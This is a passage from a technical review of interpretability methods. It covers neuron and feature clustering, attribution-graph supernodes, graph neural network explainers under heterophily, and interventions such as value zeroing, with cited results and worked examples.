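Clustering made the method about seven times faster and barely changed its quality. Rollout did much worse on the same model, with a deletion score of 0.41 and a pointing accuracy of 35.7%.

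The researchers justify the merging by the masks' average cosine similarity, which is 0.92 in ViT-B/16. But masks have no negative values, so even two unrelated masks with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The ablation is better evidence that the merged masks were largely redundant.

A heat map built this way has one number per pixel, so it can't show whether the model needs two regions together or either one alone. Suppose a class score is high only when both regions are visible. A mask that shows just one of them gets a low score, so neither region stands out unless some mask shows both. If either region is enough, both get high scores. This second case seems to be common, since the average class score stayed above 0.9 under the masks for about 21% of ImageNet validation images.

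### Modules of connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, cluster neurons by their connections and ignore what the neurons respond to. They treat the network as a graph in which the weight of an edge is the absolute value of the connection between two neurons. They then look for groups with a low normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_k (weight of edges leaving group k) / (total degree of group k)

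A neuron's degree is the sum of its edge weights. The n-cut has one term per group, each between 0 and 1, so it is between 0 and 12 for the 12 groups used in the main experiments. Finding the exact best grouping is impractical for large networks, so the team used spectral clustering, which computes the patterns that vary least across strong edges and runs k-means on them.

Any uneven set of weights will produce some clusters, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again, 50 or 100 times, for comparison. The table gives average results, mostly for networks after they had pruned 90% of the weights. Some of these networks also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between groups.

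| Network | n-cut | n-cut when shuffled | Share crossing between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| The same with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
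| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

All six ImageNet networks in the study were more clusterable than at least 99% of their shuffled versions, but for some the difference was tiny. Inception-V3 has a low n-cut mainly because of its architecture, since shuffling its weights hardly changes the n-cut. In several of the other networks, most of the connection weight runs between groups, so a description of the groups alone would leave most of it out.

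Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the other, the two digits matched and the network had to name the digit. After pruning, the networks that added had an n-cut 0.72 below their shuffled versions, and the others only 0.11 below. This supports the idea, but the test compares overall scores and doesn't show that any one group processed one of the digits.

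In another experiment, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets had an n-cut between those of networks trained on each dataset alone. If groups specialised in different types of input, the mixed network should have been more clusterable than both. The number of groups also matters, since with only two groups, none of 40 pruned networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions.

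### Two senders and two receivers

Suppose two neurons, the senders, each connect to two neurons in the next layer, the receivers, and all four connections have a weight of 1. Every neuron then has a degree of 2. There are two natural ways to split the four neurons into pairs.

- **One sender with one receiver.** Each group has a total degree of 4, and 2 of its edges leave it. The n-cut is 2/4 + 2/4 = 1.
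- **Senders in one group, receivers in the other.** Each group again has a total degree of 4, but all 4 edges leave it. The n-cut is 4/4 + 4/4 = 2, the worst possible value for two groups.

Minimising the n-cut therefore groups each sender with a receiver, which hides the two roles. The choice of partner is arbitrary, because the other pairing also scores 1. Spectral clustering has the same bias. The pattern that assigns 1 to senders and −1 to receivers changes sign across every edge, so it has the highest frequency (λ = 2), and the algorithm keeps only the lowest.

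This is a serious limitation in ordinary feed-forward networks, because neurons in the same layer have no direct connections. Grouping neurons by layer would always give the worst possible n-cut, even though the layers are the steps of the computation. The absolute values also make a sender that activates a receiver look the same as one that suppresses it.

A stochastic block model can recover the two roles. In this model, each node belongs to a hidden group, and the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of the two nodes it connects. Fitting the model means finding the groups and probabilities that make the observed graph most likely. The model does not require edges to be more common within groups than between them.

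The four neurons form six pairs, four of which have an edge. If the groups are senders and receivers, the model can set the probability of an edge to 0 within groups and 1 between them, which predicts all six pairs correctly and gives a likelihood of 1. If each group has one sender and one receiver, both pairs within groups have an edge, but only two of the four pairs between groups do. The best fit is then a probability of 1 within groups and ½ between them, so the likelihood is (½)⁴ = 1/16.

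| Groups | n-cut (lower is better) | Likelihood under the block model (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One sender with one receiver | 1 | 1/16 |
| Senders and receivers | 2 | 1 |

A block model's table of edge probabilities plays much the same role as a compatibility matrix for a heterophilous graph, except that the model has to infer the labels. In a layered network, a block model with few groups may only recover the layers. Adding groups never worsens the fit, so researchers need to penalize complexity. Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025), in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of the data, and their method returns a single cluster when there is no real structure. They tested it on synthetic data and on gene activity in the human brain, so the method's value for neural networks is still a conjecture.

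### Same inputs, different effects

Two neurons can respond to the same images but push the network towards different answers. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much this matters for clustering. They used two "upstream" measures of similarity, which depend on what drives a neuron:

- how strongly two neurons' activities vary together across images
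- how alike the neurons are in their sensitivity to each pixel

Two "downstream" measures depend on what the neuron affects:

- how alike the neurons' effects on the outputs are
- how much the effect of one neuron on the training loss depends on the other

There are eight measures, counting versions with and without normalisation. The researchers trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and kept the 249 with at least 80% accuracy. For each measure, they looked for clusters in each hidden layer with much more similarity than chance would produce.

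The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream ones, but the two families agreed little with each other, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Untrained networks had the same split, and training narrowed it only slightly. A cluster of neurons that respond alike is therefore poor evidence of a shared effect, at least in these small networks.

Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised the modularity score more than anything else they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near copies of each other. A higher score can therefore reflect redundancy instead of a division of labour. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in the study by Filan and colleagues.

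All eight measures also use absolute values, so two neurons count as similar if one is active exactly when the other is silent, or if they have opposite effects on every output. This is reasonable for finding neurons that process the same information, but a researcher who described such a cluster by its average effect could conclude that it does nothing.

### Clusters of learned features

Recent work more often clusters the features of sparse autoencoders. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links two features when whether one fired on a text strongly predicts whether the other did. It keeps the strongest 1% of these links and applies the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely linked groups. Dropping groups of fewer than four features leaves 814 clusters.

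The links depend on features firing together, so the features in a cluster can have different meanings. But the links rarely capture features that fire together less often than chance would predict. If two features each fire on 1% of texts and always do so together, their normalised score is 1. If they never fire together, the score is only about 0.002, because two rare features would seldom coincide anyway. Two alternatives that a model chooses between would therefore probably end up in different clusters.

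*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies a similar method to Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It finds 141 modules, which cover at least 96% of the active features in every layer. But it builds the modules one layer at a time, so no module can contain both a feature and the next-layer features that depend on it.

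The choice of similarity measure also matters. A feature's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the representation, and many studies compare features by the cosine between these vectors. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) instead compares which tokens occur together near each feature's strongest activations. In GPT-2 Small, this method recovered families such as code features and punctuation features with a purity of 0.516, compared with 0.000 for decoder vectors. The study is a proof of concept and defined the families by rough rules, but it shows that features can activate in similar contexts without having similar decoder vectors.

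### Supernodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features or neurons contributed to a model's answer and how they influenced each other. Researchers make the graph readable by grouping its nodes into "supernodes". They usually do this by hand, which can take one or two hours per graph, but several methods now automate it.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) describes each feature by the contexts in which it fires most strongly. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one set of contexts into the other, and the method groups features into supernodes so that the distances within each group are small. A language model tests a supernode by writing a caption for half of its features and then trying to pick out another member from a mixed set. On graphs of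 200 features from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 53% for groups based on how strongly features influence each other.

The test gives higher scores to groups whose members share a meaning, so it can't show which grouping is closer to the model's computation. A supernode that joined a cause to its effect would score badly even if the two always worked together.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. This costs about five cents for a small graph. The prompts included questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model being studied first has to work out that the state is Texas. The method found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. But it ignores how features influence each other, and its labels for arithmetic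 were too coarse to capture the known structure.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, which is again an upstream measure. ADAG, from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses both upstream and downstream measures. It records how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. The team often saw neurons with similar inputs push the answer in opposite directions, a problem that Lange and colleagues' results would lead us to expect.

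ADAG computes a cosine similarity for the inputs and another for the effects, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the effects are opposed, the result is 0 however similar the inputs are. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 14.4% for k-means on the combined data.

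### When a cluster is a functional unit

Clusters of similar units are still useful summaries if the explanation also reports the links between clusters. In the Dallas example, the features for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin" belong in separate groups. The links from one group to the next show how the model gets from the city to the state and then to its capital. A graph of supernodes includes these links, which a list of concepts omits.

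Merging nodes can still hide links of opposite sign, because their contributions cancel in the supernode's total. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately avoids this. So does keeping features with opposite-sign links in separate supernodes, as ADAG does.

No study here measured whether clustering loses more when the parts of a computation are less alike. That claim follows from the definitions and the sender-receiver example. The evidence that clusters depend on the chosen measure is direct, but most of it comes from small networks. To show that a particular cluster is a functional unit, researchers would need several kinds of evidence:

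- The cluster should be clearer than those in a suitable random comparison, such as a network with shuffled weights.
- It should reappear when the researchers retrain the network, change the number of clusters or use another reasonable measure of similarity.
- Its members should have similar inputs and similar effects, or the explanation should say how their roles differ.
- Changing the whole cluster should affect the output as the explanation predicts, and more than changing a random group of the same size.

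Removing a group's members one at a time would help show whether they are near copies, like the neurons that dropout produces, or do different parts of one job, like a sender and a receiver. Losing one near copy should make little difference, but losing either the sender or the receiver could stop the job from being done.

ADAG comes closer to meeting these conditions than the other methods here. It compares both inputs and effects, and switching off its "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. But the team chose the number of clusters by hand, and the clusters overlap considerably. With 64 clusters, the average silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean better-separated clusters.

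## Explaining graph neural networks when neighbours differ

While clustering groups the parts of a model, a graph explainer usually picks out a small part of the input, such as the edges behind one prediction. Graph datasets come with labels and fixed edges, so researchers can vary homophily and measure how the explanations change. Such tests are rare, and many of the reasons to expect problems are still inferences from how the explainers work.

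### Learned edge masks

*GNNExplainer* (2019) looks for a subgraph G_S that carries as much information as possible about the network's prediction Y:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S)

Training the network fixes H(Y), so the method in effect minimises the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only G_S. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts these weights by gradient descent. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes such methods in general as minimising the prediction error on the masked graph plus a penalty on the mask, then keeping the k edges with the highest weights.

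This objective does not compare the two ends of an edge, so an unlike neighbour can get a high weight if the prediction depends on it. The limit on size is more of a problem because, as *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) points out, these methods imply that only one region of the graph matters and that the rest can be discarded.

Suppose a network must infer a node's class from its neighbours alone in the completely heterophilous graphs with four classes. An explanation needs only one edge if each class links to a single partner class, but at least three if each class links equally to the three others. An explainer limited to two edges would therefore be enough for the first graph but not the second. This follows from the definitions and suggests that explanation size depends more on label informativeness than on heterophily.

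PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one small network to score edges across many predictions. According to *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2024), each edge's score depends on the final representations of the two nodes it connects. PGExplainer has no explicit preference for similar neighbours, but it may struggle to tell a scammer's edges from an honest customer's if message passing has made the two nodes' representations nearly identical. This limitation is inferred from how the method scores edges.

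It does have an optional connectivity penalty, which encourages the explanation to include an edge if it already includes an adjacent one. This would be unhelpful for a node with one informative neighbour and many irrelevant ones. The original experiments left the penalty out, but *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* describes a term of this kind as part of the objective, so it's worth checking which version a study used.

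Information in a standard graph network moves one edge per layer, so in a network with L layers, a node's prediction can't depend on anything more than L edges away. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) restricts its explainers to nodes within that distance, which loses no information for such networks. However, Wang and colleagues describe networks for heterophilous graphs that also collect messages from distant nodes, because similar nodes may be far apart. An explainer confined to the original neighbourhood would miss those messages.

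GNNExplainer can also score node features, but these scores are unstable. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks to distinguish types of random graph. The networks were perfectly accurate, but the importance of features such as a node's number of neighbours varied substantially with the architecture, the settings and the random seed. The explanations could still be correct, because different networks may use different features, but the variation makes it risky to generalise from one trained network.

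### Connected subgraphs

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for a whole subgraph instead of scoring edges separately. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the search as a tree. The search starts from the full graph, and each step prunes some nodes to leave a connected subgraph.

SubgraphX ranks candidate subgraphs by their Shapley value, the average increase in the network's score when the subgraph is added to various sets of other nodes. This suits predictions that depend on a combination of nodes. Suppose the score is 1 when two unlike neighbours are both present and 0 otherwise. Adding either one to an empty graph leaves the score at 0, but adding a subgraph that contains both raises it to 1. To save time, the method considers only interactions within the range of message passing.

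Of the explainers here, SubgraphX most clearly favours compact regions, because it considers only connected subgraphs. Suppose a and d determine the label of v in the chain a – b – v – c – d. The smallest connected subgraph containing both is the entire chain, so a limit of three nodes would exclude at least one of them. The restriction can be more serious when a network classifies a whole graph, because the network then combines the representations of all nodes, and two regions can matter jointly even if they are far apart.

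### Gradients and walks

Gradient methods don't require the important nodes to be connected or similar, but they describe only the effects of small changes to a node's features, and many versions discard the sign of those effects.

GNN-LRP, from *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020), assigns relevance to walks. A walk is a route that information can take through the network. It has one step per layer, and a step can stay at the same node. The method applies layer-wise relevance propagation repeatedly, each time keeping only the relevance that passes through the next node on the walk.

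The subtracting version of the two-token swap, with starting values of 3 and 1, shows what this adds. After two layers, the first node's value of 4 is the sum of four walks:

| Walk ending at the first node | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Stays at the first node throughout | 3 |
| First node to second node and back | 3 |
| Second to first, then stays | −1 |
| Stays at the second, then moves to the first | −1 |

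The edge between the nodes appears in the last three walks, which add up to 1. Deleting the edge changes the output from 4 to 3, so a deletion test would also give it an importance of 1. This score is small because negative contributions totalling −2 mostly cancel a positive contribution of 3. GNN-LRP has no rule that favours links between similar nodes, and in this linear example its signed scores recover all four contributions exactly. In a network with non-linear steps, it relies on the same approximations as layer-wise relevance propagation.

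The drawback is the number of walks. If every node has nine neighbours and a walk can also stay in place, a three-layer network has 1,000 walks ending at each node. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the search for the most relevant walks from exponential to polynomial time. Its method is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through nodes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) instead adds up the relevance of walks to score a subgraph. The sum is easier to read, but walks with opposite signs can again cancel.

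### Explanations by similar examples

Some networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) mentions several, including one proposed by Dai and Wang in 2021. Their network classifies a node by finding the labelled nodes most similar to it in features and local structure, and presents those nodes as the explanation.

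The method uses similarity for both prediction and explanation, but the similar nodes can be anywhere in the graph, so linked nodes don't need to be alike. It could explain why it flagged a scammer by showing other scammers with similar calling patterns, even if no two scammers ever call each other. Problems could arise if it compares representations that message passing has already blended with those of honest customers. The list of similar scammers also wouldn't show which calls led the method to flag this one. These points follow from the method's design and still need testing on heterophilous graphs.

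### GraphXAI

The closest thing to a controlled test of homophily comes from Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Their library, GraphXAI, includes a generator called ShapeGGen that creates graphs with known correct explanations. For the main comparison, it works like this:

1. It creates 1,200 small subgraphs, each built around a five-node "house", and joins some of them.
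2. It labels each node by whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood.
3. It gives each node 11 features, four of which are related to its label.
4. It adjusts features that are unrelated to the labels, using a homophily setting η. This is 1 for the homophilic version and −1 for the heterophilic one.

The correct explanation for a node consists of the houses within three steps of it, which is as far as information can travel in the team's three-layer networks. The final graph has 13,150 nodes and 46,472 edges.

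Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers and kept the top 25% of what each one ranked. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the explanation and the correct answer, divided by everything that appears in either. They measured unfaithfulness as

1 − exp(−KL)

where KL is the divergence between the network's prediction on the full neighbourhood and its prediction on the masked version. The result is 0 if the prediction stays the same and approaches 1 as the two predictions diverge. The table gives the scores on the homophilic graph for one of the two architectures. Only three of the explainers produce edge scores.

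| Explainer | Node accuracy | Node unfaithfulness | Edge accuracy | Edge unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.19 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.55 | – | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.13 | 0.54 | – | – |
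| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

SubgraphX did best on nodes, perhaps because the correct explanations are made of compact houses. On edges, it was the most accurate but the least faithful, even less so than a random choice. PGExplainer had the reverse result. The networks may therefore have relied on something other than the edges that the generator counts as correct.

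When the team compared the homophilic and heterophilic versions, explanations were 55.98% more faithful on the homophilic one. This is direct evidence that explainers can do worse when linked nodes have different features. But several things limit what one can conclude from it:

- The two versions have the same edges and labels, so the result concerns unlike features and not unlike labels.
- The adjustment also changes how features relate to labels. With η = 1, it makes linked nodes of the same class more alike and nodes of different classes less alike, and η = −1 reverses this. The heterophilic task may therefore be harder, and the study doesn't give the networks' accuracy on each version.
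- The comparison covers only unfaithfulness. The study plots the scores of individual explainers without listing them, and it gives no random baseline for the heterophilic graph.
- The base of the percentage is unclear. The eight node scores in the table average 0.48. If that were 56% below the heterophilic average, the latter would be 1.09, which is impossible on this scale. If the heterophilic average is instead 56% higher, it is about 0.75.

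The size of the correct explanation mattered about as much as homophily. Unfaithfulness was 59.98% lower when the generator used triangles instead of the larger house shapes.

In GraphXAI's molecular benchmarks, SubgraphX had the highest accuracy of any explainer, at 0.37, on the benzene task, where a network has to find one ring. Another task requires both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, which can be in separate parts of the molecule. SubgraphX scored 0.008 on that task, compared with 0.087 for random explanations. Its requirement for a connected subgraph may be responsible, but Grad-CAM has no such requirement and scored only 0.005.

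An explanation can also be correct about the model without revealing why the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues applied PGExplainer to a network trained on the synthetic graphs they had relabelled to be more heterophilous. In one example, PGExplainer highlighted the same ring of nodes before and after the relabelling. The network first predicted the node's class correctly, then got it wrong when most of the ring's other nodes had a different label. The ring is a plausible source of the error, but an edge mask doesn't show what the neighbours contributed. Wang and colleagues present such cases as pictures and don't score the explainer.

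### Attention Graphs

Graph transformers let nodes attend to one another as tokens do, so their attention weights look like a ready-made explanation. El and colleagues turn them into an "Attention Graph" by averaging over heads and multiplying the resulting matrices across layers. They tested four architectures:

- fixed weights on a node's neighbours
- learned weights on a node's neighbours
- learned weights on all nodes, with a bonus for nearby ones
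- learned weights on all nodes, without a bonus

To compare attention with the original graph, the team set a threshold that kept only the strongest attention links, about as many as the graph has edges. The table shows the two architectures that can attend to all nodes, each in its largest version, with two layers and two heads. The final column gives the F1 score expected if the same number of links were placed at random, calculated from the size of each graph.

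| Dataset | Edge homophily | Accuracy with bonus | Accuracy without | F1 with bonus | F1 without | F1 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 86% | 69% | 37.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Citeseer | 74% | 74% | 69% | 39.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chameleon | 24% | 63% | 50% | 34.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Squirrel | 22% | 44% | 36% | 50.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Wisconsin | 20% | 78% | 81% | 41.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
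| Cornell | 13% | 62% | 70% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Texas | 11% | 75% | 77% | 47.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Across all model sizes, F1 ranged from 28% to 86% with the bonus and stayed below 4% without it. The low scores are close to chance, so unrestricted attention hardly recovered the graph, whether homophilous or heterophilous.

The bonus is one divided by the distance between two nodes, so it is largest for direct neighbours. The biased models can therefore get higher F1 scores without discovering the edges. If the learned part of every attention score were equal, a one-layer model would give each neighbour more attention than any more distant node, and its F1 would be nearly perfect. F1 scores of 28% to 86% thus partly measure how far training moved attention away from the edges.

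El and colleagues conclude that different architectures can reach similar accuracy on heterophilous graphs while using different attention patterns. Their results support this on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, the three small university datasets with known benchmark flaws, but on Chameleon and Squirrel the models with the bonus were clearly more accurate.

The biased models often attended strongly to the node itself, which El and colleagues interpret as reliance on the node's own features. But the formula for the bonus is undefined at a distance of zero, so this pattern could partly depend on how the code handles that case. The unrestricted models had vertical stripes in their attention matrices because many nodes attended to the same few. The team calls these few "reference nodes" and suggests that the model classifies other nodes by comparing them with these.

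Multiplication can make such stripes stronger by itself. Suppose that two layers have the same attention matrix:

A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]], so AA = [[0.72, 0.28], [0.56, 0.44]]

In each layer, the second node gives most of its attention to itself, but in the product, most of its weight is on the first node. The first column now has the larger entry in both rows, forming a stripe. As with rollout, each multiplication makes the rows more alike, but the effect is stronger here because Attention Graphs leave out the residual connection. The Dobrushin coefficient of the product is 0.16, whereas rollout's half-and-half rule would give 0.49.

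This could explain why the team saw more pronounced stripes in two-layer models, although it can't explain stripes in one-layer models. An untrained model of the same size would be a useful control. If it had similar stripes, the stripes in trained models would be poor evidence of a learned strategy. El and colleagues didn't report this comparison, so the alternative explanation is still an inference.

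Attention Graphs also leave out the transmitted values, so a reference node could receive a lot of attention and contribute very little. The paper justifies averaging the heads by showing that their attention weights were never negatively correlated, but the heads could still write opposite content.

### Attention over meta-paths

Heterogeneous graphs have several types of node or edge. A meta-path is a sequence of types, such as paper–author–paper, which links papers with a shared author. A network called HAN processes each meta-path separately and combines the results using one attention weight per meta-path. People often read these weights as the importance of each kind of relationship.

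In *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained HAN 100 times on each of three datasets and tested whether runs with more attention on a path also had higher gradient-based importance for it. They repeated this with HAN-GCN, a version without attention between nodes within a path.

| Dataset | Rank correlation, HAN | Rank correlation, HAN-GCN |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.62 | 0.56 |
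| DBLP | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.79 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Attention matched importance in most cases, but not for HAN on DBLP. The high correlations may arise partly because the network multiplies each path's output by its attention weight, so that weight also scales the gradient that passes back to the path. The researchers say their measure captures consistency, not necessarily correctness.

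On IMDB, HAN-GCN put nearly all its attention on one path, but it performed better when the researchers forced it to weight both paths equally. This was also the case where attention and gradients were most highly correlated. The two measures can therefore agree on a path's importance while the model makes little use of helpful information from the other path.

Jiang and colleagues also compared explainers with random masks, measuring how often the prediction stayed the same when they kept only the elements an explainer ranked highest. On DBLP, GNNExplainer scored 96% with HAN, compared with 78% for a random mask. With HAN-GCN, it scored 72%, compared with 93% for the random mask. They suspect that GNNExplainer's fractional edge weights poorly predict what happens when the test removes edges entirely.

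This evidence shows that attention can be a poor guide to importance in graph networks, even when each weight refers to a clearly defined relationship. The evidence does not measure heterophily.

### Disagreement between faithfulness metrics

The choice of faithfulness metric matters for graph explainers too. Azzolin and colleagues distinguish sufficiency metrics, which keep the explanation and change the rest of the graph, from necessity metrics, which change the explanation.

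They prove that an explanation can score well or badly on either kind depending on which changes the metric allows. In one of their experiments, a network ranked first on sufficiency when they removed random edges and swapped in parts of other graphs, but second when they only removed random edges. The explanations were the same in both tests.

Common necessity metrics also fail to penalise irrelevant edges. In a one-layer network on a long chain of nodes, only the first node and its neighbour affect the first node's prediction. The ideal explanation contains just the edge between them, and one that includes the whole chain consists mostly of irrelevant edges. A metric that deletes the entire explanation gives both the same score, because each deletion cuts the first node off from its neighbour. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead, so the test is less likely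 to remove the relevant edge from an explanation with many irrelevant ones. When they enlarged explanations from 30% to 90% of the edges, a standard metric rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

Perfect faithfulness isn't always useful either. Some networks are injective, meaning different inputs always give different representations. The team proves that, for these networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's label is the whole neighbourhood within range. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, and it includes every unlike neighbour, even those that had little influence.

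A later study, *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), reports a more serious failure in self-explaining networks. These networks have a selector, which picks a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier, which makes a prediction from that subgraph. The study shows that the selector can use the subgraph to encode the answer. In one example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then picks the green node for one answer and the violet node for the other. The classifier reads the colour and is always right, but the explanation contains only nodes irrelevant to the task.

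The team trained networks to produce such explanations, with little loss of accuracy. They then measured how often each faithfulness metric rejected the explanations, allowing 50 changes per graph. Higher rejection rates are better because the explanations were designed to be unfaithful. The table shows the results for GSAT, one of the three networks they tested.

| What the metric does | Coloured nodes | Handwritten digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
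|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything outside the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Removes the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Swaps the rest with another graph's | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Removes random edges outside the explanation | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Perturbs the graph using the explainer's scores | 50% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

EST is the team's own metric. It keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the original graph and records the largest change in the prediction. It was the most reliable metric overall, but it can reject a good explanation if one of these partial graphs is unlike the graphs the network was trained on. It also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that includes everything relevant.

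Misleading explanations also appeared without manipulation. One network classified handwritten digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the same dataset, GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations.

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for most of these tests. When Jiang and colleagues removed low-ranked nodes from IMDB, HAN-GCN's performance dropped, but a new model trained on the reduced graphs recovered most of the loss and sometimes exceeded the original. The remaining nodes held enough information, but the first model couldn't use it properly. GraphXAI's unfaithfulness score similarly depends on how a network responds to a masked graph. A network trained on heterophilic features might be more sensitive to masking, so the 56% gap may not be entirely due to the explainers.

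## Testing explanations by changing the computation

Deletion tests and edge masks change a model's input. Researchers can also change something inside a running model, such as a head's output or the content one token passes to another, and measure how the model's output changes. These interventions don't compare linked units, so they don't assume that the units are alike. If token B affects token A, changing B's contribution changes A, whether or not the tokens are similar and whether the contribution adds or subtracts.

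The definition implies that interventions have the greatest advantage when the linked units are unlike. This is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here sorted links by how similar the joined units are. An intervention's result also depends on what the researchers change and what they change it to.

### One subtraction, several interventions

Suppose token A holds the number 6 and token B holds 2. Two heads each put all of A's attention on B. One subtracts B's number from A, and the other adds half of it. A later step turns negative numbers into zero, so A's output is

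max(0, 6 − 2 + 1) = 5

Overall, B subtracts 1. Suppose there is also a second input that is identical except that B holds 10, which gives an output of max(0, 6 − 10 + 5) = 1. Here is what happens to the original output of 5 under different interventions:

| Intervention | New output | Actual change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete B, so that both heads attend to A | 3 | −2 | – |
| Zero what B transmits (value zeroing) | 6 | +1 | +1 |
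| Zero the subtracting head's output (ablation) | 7 | +2 | +2 |
| Replace B's 2 with 10 (activation patching) | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Replace it only in the subtracting head (path patching) | 0 | −5 | −8 |
| Replace it only in the adding head (path patching) | 9 | +4 | +4 |

Deleting B makes the heads attend to A instead, which lowers the output and makes it look as if B had raised it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which avoids this problem. It sets B's value vectors to zero in one layer but leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block, and compares A's new representation with the original. The difference estimates how much A's representation depends on the content B transmits in that layer.

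The published score is the cosine distance between the two versions of A. It doesn't compare A with B, but it loses information. In the example, 5 and 6 have the same sign, so the distance is 0 and B seems to have no effect. With hundreds of coordinates, a distance of 0 would be rare, but the score still can't distinguish adding from subtracting. If A would be (1, 0) without B, the distance is the same whether B adds (0, 0.5) or subtracts it. Reporting the vector difference between the two versions of A would solve this.

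The study tested value zeroing on BERT, using sentences in which one word determines the correct form of a masked word. It compared each method's scores with the blank-out test, which hides one input token at a time:

| Method, combined across layers | Correlation, pretrained BERT | Correlation, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

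Value zeroing did best, but the correlations are modest. The study combined layers by multiplying their score matrices, as rollout does, so a single layer's score is closer to a true intervention than the combined score is.

Ablation usually removes a whole component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs or to some other constant. Researchers use the resulting change in the model's output to estimate how much the model relies on the component's actual output rather than that constant.

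### Activation patching and path patching

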